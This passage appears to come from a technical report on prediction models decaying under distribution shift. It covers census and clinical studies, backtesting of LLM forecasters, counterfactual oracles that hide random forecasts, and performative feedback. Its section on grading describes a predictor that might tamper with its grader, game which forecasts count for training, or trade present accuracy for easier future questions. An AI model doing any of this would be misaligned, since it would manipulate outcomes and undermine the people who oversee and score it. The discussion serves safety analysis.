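The changed relation accounts for 5 of the 14 points. Real predictors have too many inputs for such a table, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs. They use its probabilities to weight each case, giving the most weight to cases it cannot confidently classify as old or new.

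The hospital could calculate the rise to 15% as soon as the new patients arrived, because that calculation needs only their ages and the old error rates. It cannot calculate the 20% or the 26% until it knows which of the new patients came back. The method can work with fewer outcomes than training a new predictor, but it still needs a fair number. With 100 new outcomes, the standard error of the 20% figure would be about 4 points, almost as large as the 5-point effect. With 1,000, it would be about 1.3 points.

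The size of the effect also depends on the mix of patients used for the comparison. The changed relation would account for 2 of the 14 points with the old mix and 8 with the new one. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared mix and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little, but the exact percentages are partly a matter of convention.

A predictor can also be out of date without making larger errors. In the earlier heart-drug example, the chance of readmission fell from 40% to 25% while the risk score stayed at 40%. The expected Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.21, because a 25% risk is easier to predict than a 40% one. DISDE would count this changed relation as an improvement, although the forecasts are now 15 percentage points too high.

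A developer can measure the gain from an update by training a second predictor on recent outcomes and testing both on the same new cases. Here the updated forecast of 25% would score 0.1875, an improvement of 0.0225. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) uses this comparison to define a shift over time.

### From the diagnosis to the repair

Cai and colleagues tested their method, DISDE, on a model that uses census records to predict whether a person has a job. They trained the model in West Virginia and deliberately left out education, which differs between West Virginia and Maryland. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and DISDE attributed much of the loss to a changed relation. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland, even though it was trained only on outcomes from West Virginia.

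They also trained models on samples with too many young people. When the sample contained nobody over 25, DISDE attributed most of the loss to inputs that were missing from the old data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but underrepresented, reweighting the existing cases alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers designed these shifts, so they already knew the right diagnosis, but the examples show how a diagnosis can spare a developer from collecting new outcomes.

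They then used the method on satellite images. The training images were from before 2013, and the test images were from 2016 onward and came from a different mix of regions. One network was trained to represent old and new images alike, without using any new outcomes. Compared with an ordinary network, it lost less accuracy to input shift but more to a changed relation between its representation and land use, and it was no more accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues had shown in theory that such networks can fail in this way.

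### Comparisons between states

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 172 pairs of old and new settings from eight datasets. It is a revised version of the paper with the Californian income classifiers. Changed relations were the most common kind of shift. For example, when a model that predicts public health insurance was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, changed relations accounted for more of the lost accuracy than input shift did. Training methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

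In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended this work to 7,650 pairs of US states, with 2,550 pairs for each of three census tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved in the past year, or has public health insurance. DISDE again attributed most of the losses to changed relations. Zeng and colleagues attribute the changes to missing variables, which fits the Puerto Rico result, where adding English proficiency removed most of the loss.

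For each pair, they trained a predictor on 20,000 people from one state and tested it on another. They wrote each census record out as text, had a language model convert the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network to make the prediction. They tried two ways of adapting the network to the new state. One was to fine-tune it (train it a little further) on 32 people from that state whose outcomes were known. The other was to give it Wikipedia's description of each state's economy.

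The table shows the gains for public health insurance, in macro-F1 points out of 100. The worst pairs are those with the largest losses from a changed relation.

| Change to the predictor | Average gain, all 2,550 pairs | Average gain, worst 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 32 outcomes | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Adding Wikipedia facts to the fine-tuned predictor | 1.4 | 1.7 |

On average, the facts added about as much as the 32 outcomes, but they added much less in the worst pairs. They were also less reliable. Without fine-tuning, they improved the income predictions but worsened the predictions of who had moved.

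This may be because each network trained on a single state, so the Wikipedia text was the same for every training case. The network could not learn how differences between state economies affect insurance. It was like a bill predictor that is given news of a divided government but was trained only on unified ones. English proficiency, by contrast, varies among Californians. A predictor trained on many states or built on a newer language model might make better use of the Wikipedia text.

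Facts and outcomes can therefore partly replace each other. A fact can replace outcomes from the new setting when the predictor has already learned what the fact implies, and a few outcomes can help even when nobody knows which fact is missing. But the Wikipedia result does not show that facts can replace outcomes altogether, because the researchers used another 32 outcomes from the new state to choose each network's settings, even for the versions without fine-tuning.

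### Why a few outcomes can be enough

It may seem surprising that 32 cases can improve a network trained on 20,000. The committee bill shows why this is possible after a large change. Suppose an engineer replaces the old pass rate with the rate among the $n$ most recent votes. If the true chance is $q$, random variation in those votes adds $q(1-q)/n$ to the expected Brier score. Keeping an old rate that is wrong by $d$ adds $d^2$. The new rate is therefore the better choice, on average, once

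$$n>\frac{q(1-q)}{d^2}.$$

If the chance of passing has risen from 30% to 50%, seven votes are enough. If it has risen only to 35%, the engineer needs more than 91. A neural network must relearn far more than a single rate, but the same trade-off is probably part of why fine-tuning gained the most in the worst pairs.

A developer's choice of cases to label also matters. Wang and colleagues added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. Accuracy improved more when all 250 came from the group whose relation had changed most than when they came from the whole population.

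All these comparisons are between places, and the differences between two states may be larger than the changes within one state over several years. States can differ in their industries, laws and languages, sometimes for decades. But a new law can also change a relation within one state overnight. The share of decay due to changed relations may therefore be quite different for a predictor that stays in one place.

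### Decay over time

Wang and colleagues trained a model on New Yorkers' public insurance coverage in 2010 and tested it on New Yorkers in 2017. This time, input shift accounted for more of the lost accuracy than the changed relation did.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), an earlier census study, seems to contradict this. It compared data from 2014 and 2018 within states and found that a change in outcome rates fitted better than an input shift. Between states, an input shift fitted better. But the study tested which distributions had changed, and a clear change in the outcome rate may reduce accuracy only slightly. An outcome rate can also change because the mix of people has changed, even if the relation has not.

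The same ambiguity affects the 15 prediction tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023). A model's original accuracy and the change in the outcome rate together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new cases. All the shifts were between groups or places, such as schools, regions or types of health insurance.

Hospital data are harder to divide, because one event can cause both kinds of shift. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) gives the example of new coding standards, which can change both the recorded inputs and the definition of the outcome. When hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes, a predictor that used the codes directly would have received codes that were absent from its training data. DISDE would then have little or no overlap between the old and new data to use for comparison,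 although a table matching old codes to new ones could restore much of it.

Some clinical evidence for changed relations concerns only the inputs. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) reports "concept drift" in intensive-care records between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022, based on slight changes in patients' average heart and breathing rates. Without a comparison of outcomes for patients with the same readings, these changes show at most a shift in the inputs.

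*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a more recent method, which looks for the subgroups in which a model does worse and tests whether the inputs or the outcomes have shifted. One application predicts 30-day readmission of heart-failure patients, but it compares an academic hospital with one that serves poorer patients, not one year with another.

Ji and colleagues provide the broadest clinical evidence on change over time, using insurance claims from more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each of 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on current patients. They repeated this for years between 2015 and 2020, making 1,010 comparisons.

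The newer model was clearly better for the whole population in 9.7% of the comparisons, so being one year out of date usually made little measurable difference overall. Ji and colleagues still found at least one small group that was badly affected in 93.0% of the comparisons. However, their procedure could use the outcome to define a group, for example people aged 45 to 50 who went on to receive a cancer diagnosis. A doctor could not identify these patients in advance, so the 93% figure probably overstates how often an update would have helped a recognisable group.

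Ji and colleagues did not estimate how much of the losses came from each kind of shift. With more than 15,000 inputs, almost no two patients are alike, so they considered it impractical to estimate P(y|x) directly and compared fitted models instead. A newer model can do better because the relation has changed, or because it was trained on more patients of a kind that used to be rare.

### Extrapolating a trend

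If a relation changes gradually, a predictor may be able to use old outcomes to anticipate the change. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) adapted a neural network that reads a table of labelled cases and predicts new ones without further training. They trained it on about 31 million artificial datasets in which causal relations drift over time. Given old cases with their dates, it can estimate how a relation has been changing and extrapolate the trend.

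On ten real datasets, the method's accuracy was 81.4% on cases from the training period and 73.6% on later ones. The best rival reached 71.2% on the later cases, so the method gained 2.4 points without using any outcomes from the later period. On artificial datasets, it gained 8.9 points. On the real data, the method was barely better than its rivals at ranking cases by risk, so the improvement may have come mostly from better-adjusted probabilities. The method also depends on past changes helping to predict future ones, so it could not have predicted the legislature's sudden change of procedure.

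Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, which tested a newer standard version from the same family of models, without the special training on drift. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both kinds of shift, and its lead was larger when the relation had changed.

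### Retraining a credit model

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measured how much a lender would have gained from updating its model. They used 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018, a fifth of which ended in default. They trained the first model on loans made before 2010, then tested several updating policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

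Retraining fitted a new model to the previous three years of loans. Recalibration kept the model's ranking of borrowers but adjusted its probabilities using the previous year's outcomes. Under the triggered policy, the lender updated the model only when the inputs had changed enough, and the size of the errors helped determine which update to make. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

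| Policy | Retrainings | Recalibrations | Average AUC | Average Brier score | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.608 | 0.1468 | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0 | 9 | 0.608 | 0.1449 | 9 |
| Triggered updates | 1 | 2 | 0.641 | 0.1429 | 12 |
| Retraining every year | 9 | 0 | 0.661 | 0.1400 | 45 |

Triggered updates cost 73% less than yearly retraining and achieved about 60% of its gain in AUC. The saving assumes that a retraining costs five units and a recalibration one. These costs cover work such as computing and validation, but not collecting outcomes. The lender still had to collect just as many outcomes, because it needed each year's to check the size of the errors.

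The results probably also overstate the benefit of the triggered policy. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using data from the whole period, which a lender in 2010 would not have had. They also assumed that the outcomes of one year's loans were available in time to update the model for the next year. Solozobov estimated that this delay is usually 12 to 36 months.

Recalibration achieved only 28% of the improvement in Brier score that came from yearly retraining, so most of the avoidable error came from ranking borrowers poorly, not from misjudging the overall default rate. This could mean that the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default had changed. But the first model was trained only on loans made between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, so retraining may have helped partly by adding more cases or a wider range of borrowers. Testing a model trained on the same number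 of older loans would help separate these explanations.

The dataset also contains only loans that the lender granted, so retraining could show how approved borrowers' risks had changed but gave no direct evidence about rejected applicants.

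## Learning from outcomes the predictor could not have influenced

Updating the credit model required the outcomes of recent loans, but those loans could have been made without the model. A lender that built its first model in 2019 could have trained it on every loan from 2007 to 2018, and the model could not have affected whether those borrowers repaid. After deployment, a developer can still collect outcomes the predictor did not influence by withholding some forecasts until the outcomes are known, or by using records from places where nobody uses the predictor.

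### Training on events that are already over

Backtesting can supply such outcomes. The events should come after the model's training cutoff, or its training data may contain the answers. They should also resolve before anyone deploys the model, so that its forecasts cannot have changed the outcomes.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), published by the forecasting company Mantic with Thinking Machines Lab, describes training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. The questions were about whether an event would occur before a given date. Search agents researched each question in advance and stored what they found. The model then read this research and estimated when the event would next happen, and its reward was the Brier score.

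Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. Training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models. If $p$ is the probability given to what actually happened, the score for one question is

$$100\,(1+\log_2 p),$$

so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a certain, correct forecast scores 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the typical (geometric mean) probability on the true outcome from about 65% to 69%. Without the stored research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

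*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used questions from news articles with short open-ended answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. The table compares these two projects with two from earlier sections. The scores are not comparable across rows because they use different scales and questions.

| Study | Training outcomes | Training period | Test period | Result |
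|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantic | About 10,000 | Aug 2024 – Dec 2025 | Apr – Jun 2025 | Metaculus score 38.6 → 45.8 |
| Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 | Forecasts from Jul 2024 – Jan 2025 | Forecasts from Feb 2025 on | Brier score 0.247 → 0.179 on Metaculus questions |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 | Jan 2024 – Apr 2025 | May – Aug 2025 | An 8-billion-parameter model overtook GPT-OSS-120B on Brier score |
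| *AlphaBet* | 1,028 | Aug 2025 – Feb 2026 | Mar – May 2026 | Brier score 0.731 → 0.626, summed over all possible answers |

### How long the learned relation lasts

Mantic's test questions were new to the model, but they came from a quarter inside its training period, so it had trained on outcomes from both before and after them. The result shows that training on some events improves forecasts of others from the same period, but not how long the improvement lasts. Later training questions may also have revealed information about the test outcomes, since research stored for an October question could mention what happened in May. Mantic chose this quarter because the questions in a more recent tournament separated strong and weak forecasters less clearly.

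The other three projects tested their models on later events, which is a better way to check whether a learned relation lasts. Chandak and colleagues also split their 302 test questions by month and found that accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from May to August. They had expected this, because events further in the future should be harder to forecast. The trained models outperformed their original versions throughout. That lead should have shrunk if the relation learned in training had quickly stopped holding, but four months is a short test and August had only 47 questions.

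They also compared training in date order with training in random order and found no notable difference. If the relation between evidence and outcomes had changed much over those 16 months, training on the newest outcomes last would probably have helped. Perhaps the model mostly learned something that changes slowly, such as how confident to be. Its stated confidence also became more accurate on science and general-knowledge tests that involve no forecasting.

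Such training could therefore improve a forecaster's general judgement without teaching it about a particular change. A model trained on votes from before the legislature changed its procedure would still learn the old pass rate.

### Answers that leak into the past

A backtest is only useful if the model has no information from after the forecast date, and this is hard to ensure. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of questions that had all resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could only have resolved by January 2024 if the answer was yes, so its presence in the set reveals the answer. At least 3.8% of the questions had this problem.

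Search engines can leak answers too, even when they return only older articles. Paleka and colleagues describe a search that returned an explanation of how the Electoral College works. The article passed the date filter, but it was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

Leaks are worse in training than in testing, because training can reward the model for relying on them. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer in their text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster. After removing the leaks and other poor questions, they got better results from 10,000 questions. They also took articles from fixed monthly archives instead of a search engine, and used none from the last month before a question resolved.

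### When the safe period ends

The period between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release can be short. Chandak and colleagues trained only on events up to April 2025, when their starting model was released, so that model could not have influenced the events. But its developer had not stated a knowledge cutoff, so the model might already have known some of the answers. *AlphaBet* instead used only events from after the release of its starting model, GLM-4.5-Air, which rules out memorised answers. However, people could in principle have consulted GLM-4.5-Air about those events.

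Similarly, Mantic had been entering earlier systems in public tournaments since summer 2025, and its training questions ran to December, so the two periods overlapped. A tournament entry is very unlikely to have affected whether the United States attacked Venezuela, one of Mantic's example questions. The same overlap would be a problem for a widely read forecaster, whose predictions could influence the outcomes it later trains on.

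Once a predictor is in use, its developer has to wait for new outcomes. Live training is practical for events that resolve quickly, although *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which provides the replayed events used to train *AlphaBet*, argues that the wait makes it impractical. *FutureWorld* gathers about 2,000 candidate questions a day and keeps 500. The agent makes its forecasts at 20:00, the system looks up the outcomes at 20:30 the next day, and training uses the stored forecasts. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that also learns from next-day questions. The system saves the evidence found before each event, because searching again afterwards would find the answer. It ranked first on the FutureX leaderboard for three weeks in a row, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not remain stable as the world changes.

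Stored forecasts cannot have influenced the outcomes if nobody sees them until the outcomes are known. The developer of a deployed forecaster can hide only some of its forecasts, because users want to see them.

### Hiding a random share of forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that can only answer questions and is trained only on answers that nobody sees. On a small random share of occasions, an automated system stores the answer unseen, waits for the outcome and computes a reward. On all other occasions, people read the answer, and the reward is zero whatever happens.

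Let $F$ be the quantity to be forecast, $o$ the forecast and $E$ the event that the forecast stays hidden. With a proper scoring rule $S$, the reward is $I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $I_E$ is 1 if the forecast stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The design depends on the condition

$$\mathbb{E}(F\mid E,o)=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E).$$

When a forecast is hidden, its content does not affect the expected outcome. Publishing a forecast of a bank run could improve the forecast's score by making the run almost certain. Hiding the forecast prevents this, so the best forecast is then the chance of a run when nobody has seen a forecast.

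Armstrong notes that the condition fails if any information about the forecast gets out. A hidden hospital score still reveals information if it determines the order of names on a nurse's list.

Hiding forecasts also corrects the hospital's choice between two versions of its risk score. The version that overstated the risk won because it triggered a nurse's call. If the manager compares the versions only on patients whose risk scores nobody saw, neither version triggers calls. The version that correctly predicts 28% then narrowly wins, with an expected accuracy score of 0.2016 against 0.2025 for the one that predicts 31% (lower is better).

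Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company's profit was a fixed number if the forecast stayed hidden. If investors saw the forecast, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its error on published forecasts persisted. For example, a company that would have made 6 with its forecast hidden made 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was published. Repeated training on the published results would instead have moved the forecast to 10.5, and the company would then have made 10.5.

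Two later papers developed the idea. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws it as a diagram of causes and effects, in which the reward depends on a hypothetical world where nobody reads the answer, so the system gains nothing by influencing the real world. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the answer is hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning. This would let people read every forecast, but the system would still need some way to learn what happens when nobody reads them.

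### Why the selection must be random and unpredictable

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translated the design into ordinary machine learning. The system keeps learning while in use, so it can eventually adjust to a change. It trains on randomly selected cases, whose labels come from a process that the forecast cannot affect. Turtel and colleagues followed a similar rule by having a separate model determine outcomes without access to the forecasts. In the evaluation by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, one AI agent both looked up the outcome and scored the forecast, which gives the forecast more opportunity to affect the label.

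Dai took the rule about selection from Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The draw happens after the system has produced its answer, and the system must be unable to predict the result. The cases it trains on then don't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases should also behave well on the others.

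Suppose the hospital hid scores only on Sundays, when it mostly discharges healthier patients. The score would not have influenced those outcomes, but the patients would not be representative. If nurses knew in advance which patients would have no score, they might watch them more closely. And if a capable predictor could tell which forecasts would count toward its training, it could be accurate on those and manipulative on the others. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographic random number generator to choose which forecasts to hide, and an ordinary one should be enough for a hospital.

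Christiano's guarantee covers how the system behaves, not what happens afterwards. The company experiment met the random-selection condition, but profits still differed between hidden and published cases because investors reacted to what was published.

### Can the predictor tamper with the grading?

Dai originally argued that a predictor could not cheat if a simple, secure program compared its hidden forecast with an independent label. Alex Turner objected that this grader is a physical system, which the predictor might affect. Relying on the grader being hard to hack means running a system that may be searching for ways to cause harm. Dai replied that storing the forecast in isolation should at least greatly reduce the risk.

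Christiano pointed out that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters, does not optimise for hacking the grader. Whether training could produce a model with that aim is a separate problem, known as inner alignment. Dai accepted this but found inner alignment harder than expected. Even a model whose goal was to make its forecast match the true label could pursue that goal by changing the label. The developer would need a model that acts as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Dai recorded this change of mind in a note added to the original post.

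Another commenter, Ofer, asked whether a predictor might sacrifice accuracy now to make later questions easier. Ofer's example was a training method that scrambles the model's parameters after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. If run for long enough, this method should produce a model that arranges to succeed every time. Dai replied that gradient descent would push the model away from anything that raised its current error. Ofer agreed but maintained that the concern still applied to evolutionary methods. This fits the results of experiments by Krueger and colleagues, in which copying the best learners often produced such behaviour and plain gradient training did not.

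Evan Hubinger was less reassured, because models with objectives that extend beyond the current question might be simpler or easier for training to find. Gradient descent could then produce such a model without rewarding the broader objective. The discussion did not settle this point. The concern matters more for an agent that can run code, as the *AlphaBet* agent can, than for a model that outputs only a risk score.

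### Other forecasters and earlier versions

Hiding one predictor's forecast achieves little if people can get nearly the same forecast elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first oracle might then be predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

The fuel example, in which a published forecast $p$ raises the chance of a shortage from 10% to $0.1+0.6p$, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two services give the same forecast, each hides a random 5% of its own, and drivers react if they see either one. When the first service hides a forecast, the second still publishes in 95% of cases. The average chance of a shortage in the first service's hidden cases is therefore

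$$0.05\times 0.1+0.95\times(0.1+0.6p)=0.1+0.57p.$$

If both services keep retraining on their hidden cases, their forecasts settle at about 23%. Training on every town would have given 25%, so hiding forecasts removes hardly any of their influence. If the services used the same random draw to hide forecasts for the same towns, both would learn the correct figure of 10%. But competing companies may have little reason to coordinate, and a developer can't control whether people ask a general chatbot the same question.

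An earlier version of the same predictor can have the same effect. Drivers who saw last week's forecast may still be filling up early this week, even though this week's forecast is hidden. The developer could instead choose whole towns at random and hide every forecast for those towns over several months. This gives the influence of earlier forecasts time to fade, but drivers may still hear about forecasts for neighboring towns.

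### Places and groups without the predictor

A predictor can also learn from outcomes it did not influence without anyone hiding its predictions. A hospital that uses a readmission score can ask for records from one that does not. These records can be plentiful, and no patient loses the benefit of a score. But the two hospitals may differ in ways that reweighting cannot correct, as many of the American states did in the census studies.

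Suppose the true rate without a score is 28% at the first hospital and 33% at the second. Using the second hospital's rate at the first adds $0.05^2=0.0025$ to the expected Brier score, however many records that rate is based on. Using an estimate from a random sample of $n$ patients at the first hospital whose scores were hidden adds $0.28\times 0.72/n$, which is less than $0.0025$ once $n$ exceeds 80.

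The second hospital may still help measure a change. Suppose its readmission rate for heart patients falls from 45% to 30% after the new drug arrives, and the first hospital's rate was 40% before it began using the score. The first hospital's new rate would be 25% if the drug lowers both rates by the same number of points, or about 27% if it lowers them by the same proportion. Without outcomes from its own patients, the first hospital cannot tell which assumption is better, but either estimate is probably closer than the old 40%.

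A forecaster can also keep training on subjects it cannot influence. One *FutureWorld* question asked for the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day, which no forecast can change. Practice on such questions might keep a model's confidence accurate, but the model would not learn from them that a legislature had changed its procedure.

Forecasts that happened to go unread are less useful than they seem. People tend to look up the forecasts that matter most to them, so the unread ones are not a random sample.

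### What withheld outcomes cost

If the true rate is $q$, an estimate from $n$ outcomes has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. To reach a standard error $s$ while hiding a share $h$ of forecasts, a developer needs

$$n=\frac{q(1-q)}{s^2}\quad\text{outcomes, and}\quad \frac{n}{h}\quad\text{forecasts in total.}$$

Estimating a rate near 50% with a standard error of 5 points takes 100 outcomes. If the developer hides 5% of forecasts, the predictor has to make 2,000 forecasts to produce 100 hidden ones.

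| Aim | Hidden outcomes | Total forecasts, with 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rate near 50%, standard error 5 points | 100 | 2,000 |
| The same for ten separate groups | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Rate near 50%, standard error 2 points | 625 | 12,500 |
| Rate near 1%, standard error 0.25 points | 1,584 | 31,680 |
| Telling the 28% hospital score from the 31% one, by two standard errors | 3,584 | 71,680 |

Learning to predict a rare event takes many hidden outcomes, because the event doesn't happen in most of them. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, there is about a 37% chance that 100 hidden outcomes include no cases of it.

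Training a forecaster from scratch on hidden outcomes would take far more forecasts. Collecting 5,120 such outcomes, the number Turtel and colleagues used, would require more than 100,000. But backtesting can supply most of that training, and an update after deployment may need far fewer outcomes, since a few dozen were enough to improve some of the census predictors.

A developer can also use each outcome several times. The *AlphaBet* agent forecast its 1,028 training events on several dates each, which gave 3,965 scored forecasts. This reduced its Brier score to 0.626, from 0.668 with one date per event. The extra forecasts give the agent practice with different stages of the evidence, but ten forecasts about one bill still provide only one outcome to learn from. A developer who hides forecasts has to hide all those about the same event together, or an early one could influence the outcome.

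Collecting outcomes also takes time, during which the relation may change again. Suppose the developer gets $m$ hidden outcomes a month and collects them for $T$ months. Each takes $L$ months to resolve, and the true rate moves steadily by $v$ a month. By the time the last outcome is known, the average one describes the world as it was $L+T/2$ months ago. The estimate then adds about

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{mT}+v^2\Big(L+\frac{T}{2}\Big)^2$$

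to the expected Brier score. Collecting for longer reduces the first term but increases the second. For a hospital that discharges 500 patients a month, hides 5% of scores and is estimating a rate near 50%, the best compromises are:

| Change in the rate per month | Time to resolve | Best collection period | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 month | 5.3 months | 0.0032 |
| 3 points | 1 month | 2.3 months | 0.0085 |
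| 1 point | 12 months | 2.7 months | 0.0215 |

If the rate changed three times as fast, the hospital would have to hide about 42% of its scores to reduce the added error to 0.0032. With a 12-month delay, even hiding every score would not be enough, because the change during the delay alone adds 0.0144. The developer would have to extrapolate the trend or find earlier evidence of the outcome. By contrast, a forecaster that handled 500 next-day questions a day could hide 5% of them and have 100 outcomes in four days. But *FutureWorld* spreads its questions over many subjects by design, so few of those outcomes would concern any one relation.

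Hiding a useful forecast also harms people. In the hospital example, for every 100 patients who miss a nurse's call because their score was hidden, about 13 more return to hospital (28 instead of 15). The hospital could reduce this harm by hiding 1% of high scores and 10% of low ones, then giving each hidden high-risk case ten times the weight of a hidden low-risk case in training. The selection is still fair, because the hospital knows the probability of hiding each score. But the hospital would then need 10,000 high-risk patients to get 100 outcomes from those with hidden scores, and these outcomes would show how often high-risk patients return without a call, although most of them will get one.

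## When the relation changes because predictions are acted on

When scores are hidden from doctors, hospitals can measure how often patients return if nobody acts on a forecast. But in a hospital that uses its score, doctors act on most forecasts, and this changes the relation between a patient's record and the outcome. Most of the evidence about that change comes from outcomes the score has influenced.

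Suppose that patients with a certain record have a 40% risk of returning if untreated. Doctors give a treatment that cuts this risk to 15%, but only to patients who score above 30%. The hospital trained the score on untreated patients, so it starts at 40%. Doctors treat these patients, and 15% return. If the hospital retrains on the new outcomes, the score falls to 15%, so doctors stop the treatment and 40% return. The next retraining brings the score back to 40%.

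No single published forecast is accurate, because any score above 30% leads to a return rate of 15% and any other score leads to a return rate of 40%. An audit that compares only averages could miss the problem, because over two rounds the average score and the average return rate are both 27.5%, even though the score is wrong by 25 points each time.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) showed in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that when higher scores lead to more treatment, repeated retraining may make the score settle on one value or swing between two, depending on how strongly doctors respond. Suppose the share of patients who get the treatment rises steadily from none at a score of 10% to all at 50%. Each extra point on the score then lowers the return rate by 0.625 points, and the score settles at about 28%. If the share instead rises from none at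 20% to all at 40%, each extra point lowers the rate by 1.25 points, and the score keeps swinging between 40% and 15%.

Settling isn't necessarily good for patients. At 28% the score is accurate, but only 46% of patients get the treatment. If the hospital had kept the original score of 40%, then 75% of patients would have got the treatment and only 21% of all patients would have returned. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simplified setting that if a score is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes. A score that prevents readmissions should therefore look less accurate once it is in use.

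### Performative risk

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the standard way to describe such feedback. Let $\theta$ be a predictor's parameters, $\ell$ its loss on a case $z$, and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of cases that results from deploying it. Its performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the data. The expected Brier scores in the earlier bank-run table were performative risks.

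A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would do better on the data that the first one produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest possible. In the fuel example, where publishing a forecast $p$ gives a town a $0.1+0.6p$ chance of running dry, the stable forecast is 25% and its Brier score is 0.1875. The optimal forecast is zero, with a score of 0.10. This forecast is false, since a tenth of towns still run dry, but publishing it leads to the fewest shortages.

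The hospital has no stable forecast. A score just above 30% gives the lowest performative risk, about 0.15, compared with 0.19 for a score of 40%. Even when a stable predictor exists, it can perform very badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem whose only stable predictor has the highest performative risk of any predictor.

### Feedback combined with outside change

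These definitions assume that the data change only when the predictor does. Real deployments also face new drugs, recessions and changes in the law. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combined both sources of change in one model:

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t.$$

$D(\theta)$ is the part of the data that responds to the predictor, $P_t$ is a part that changes for outside reasons, and $\alpha_t$ is the outside part's share in round $t$. Repeated retraining fits each new predictor to the data gathered under the last one:

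$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_t(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Because outside conditions change, the stable predictor $\theta_t^{PS}$ may be different in every round. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining moves toward the current one if

$$\gamma=\frac{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\varepsilon\,\beta}{\mu}<1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the predictor changes, $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest outside share. For a single forecast with a Brier score, $\beta$ and $\mu$ are equal. The condition is then that raising the forecast by one point must move the overall outcome rate by less than one point. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable predictor by at most $\gamma$.

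Suppose half the towns in the fuel example never see the forecast and have a 20% chance of running dry. When the forecast is $p$, the overall rate is $0.15+0.3p$, so repeated retraining settles at 21.4%, with each round reducing the remaining gap to 30% of its previous size. If a refinery strike raises the chance in those towns to 30%, the stable forecast rises to 28.6%. The next two retrainings give 26.4% and 27.9%.

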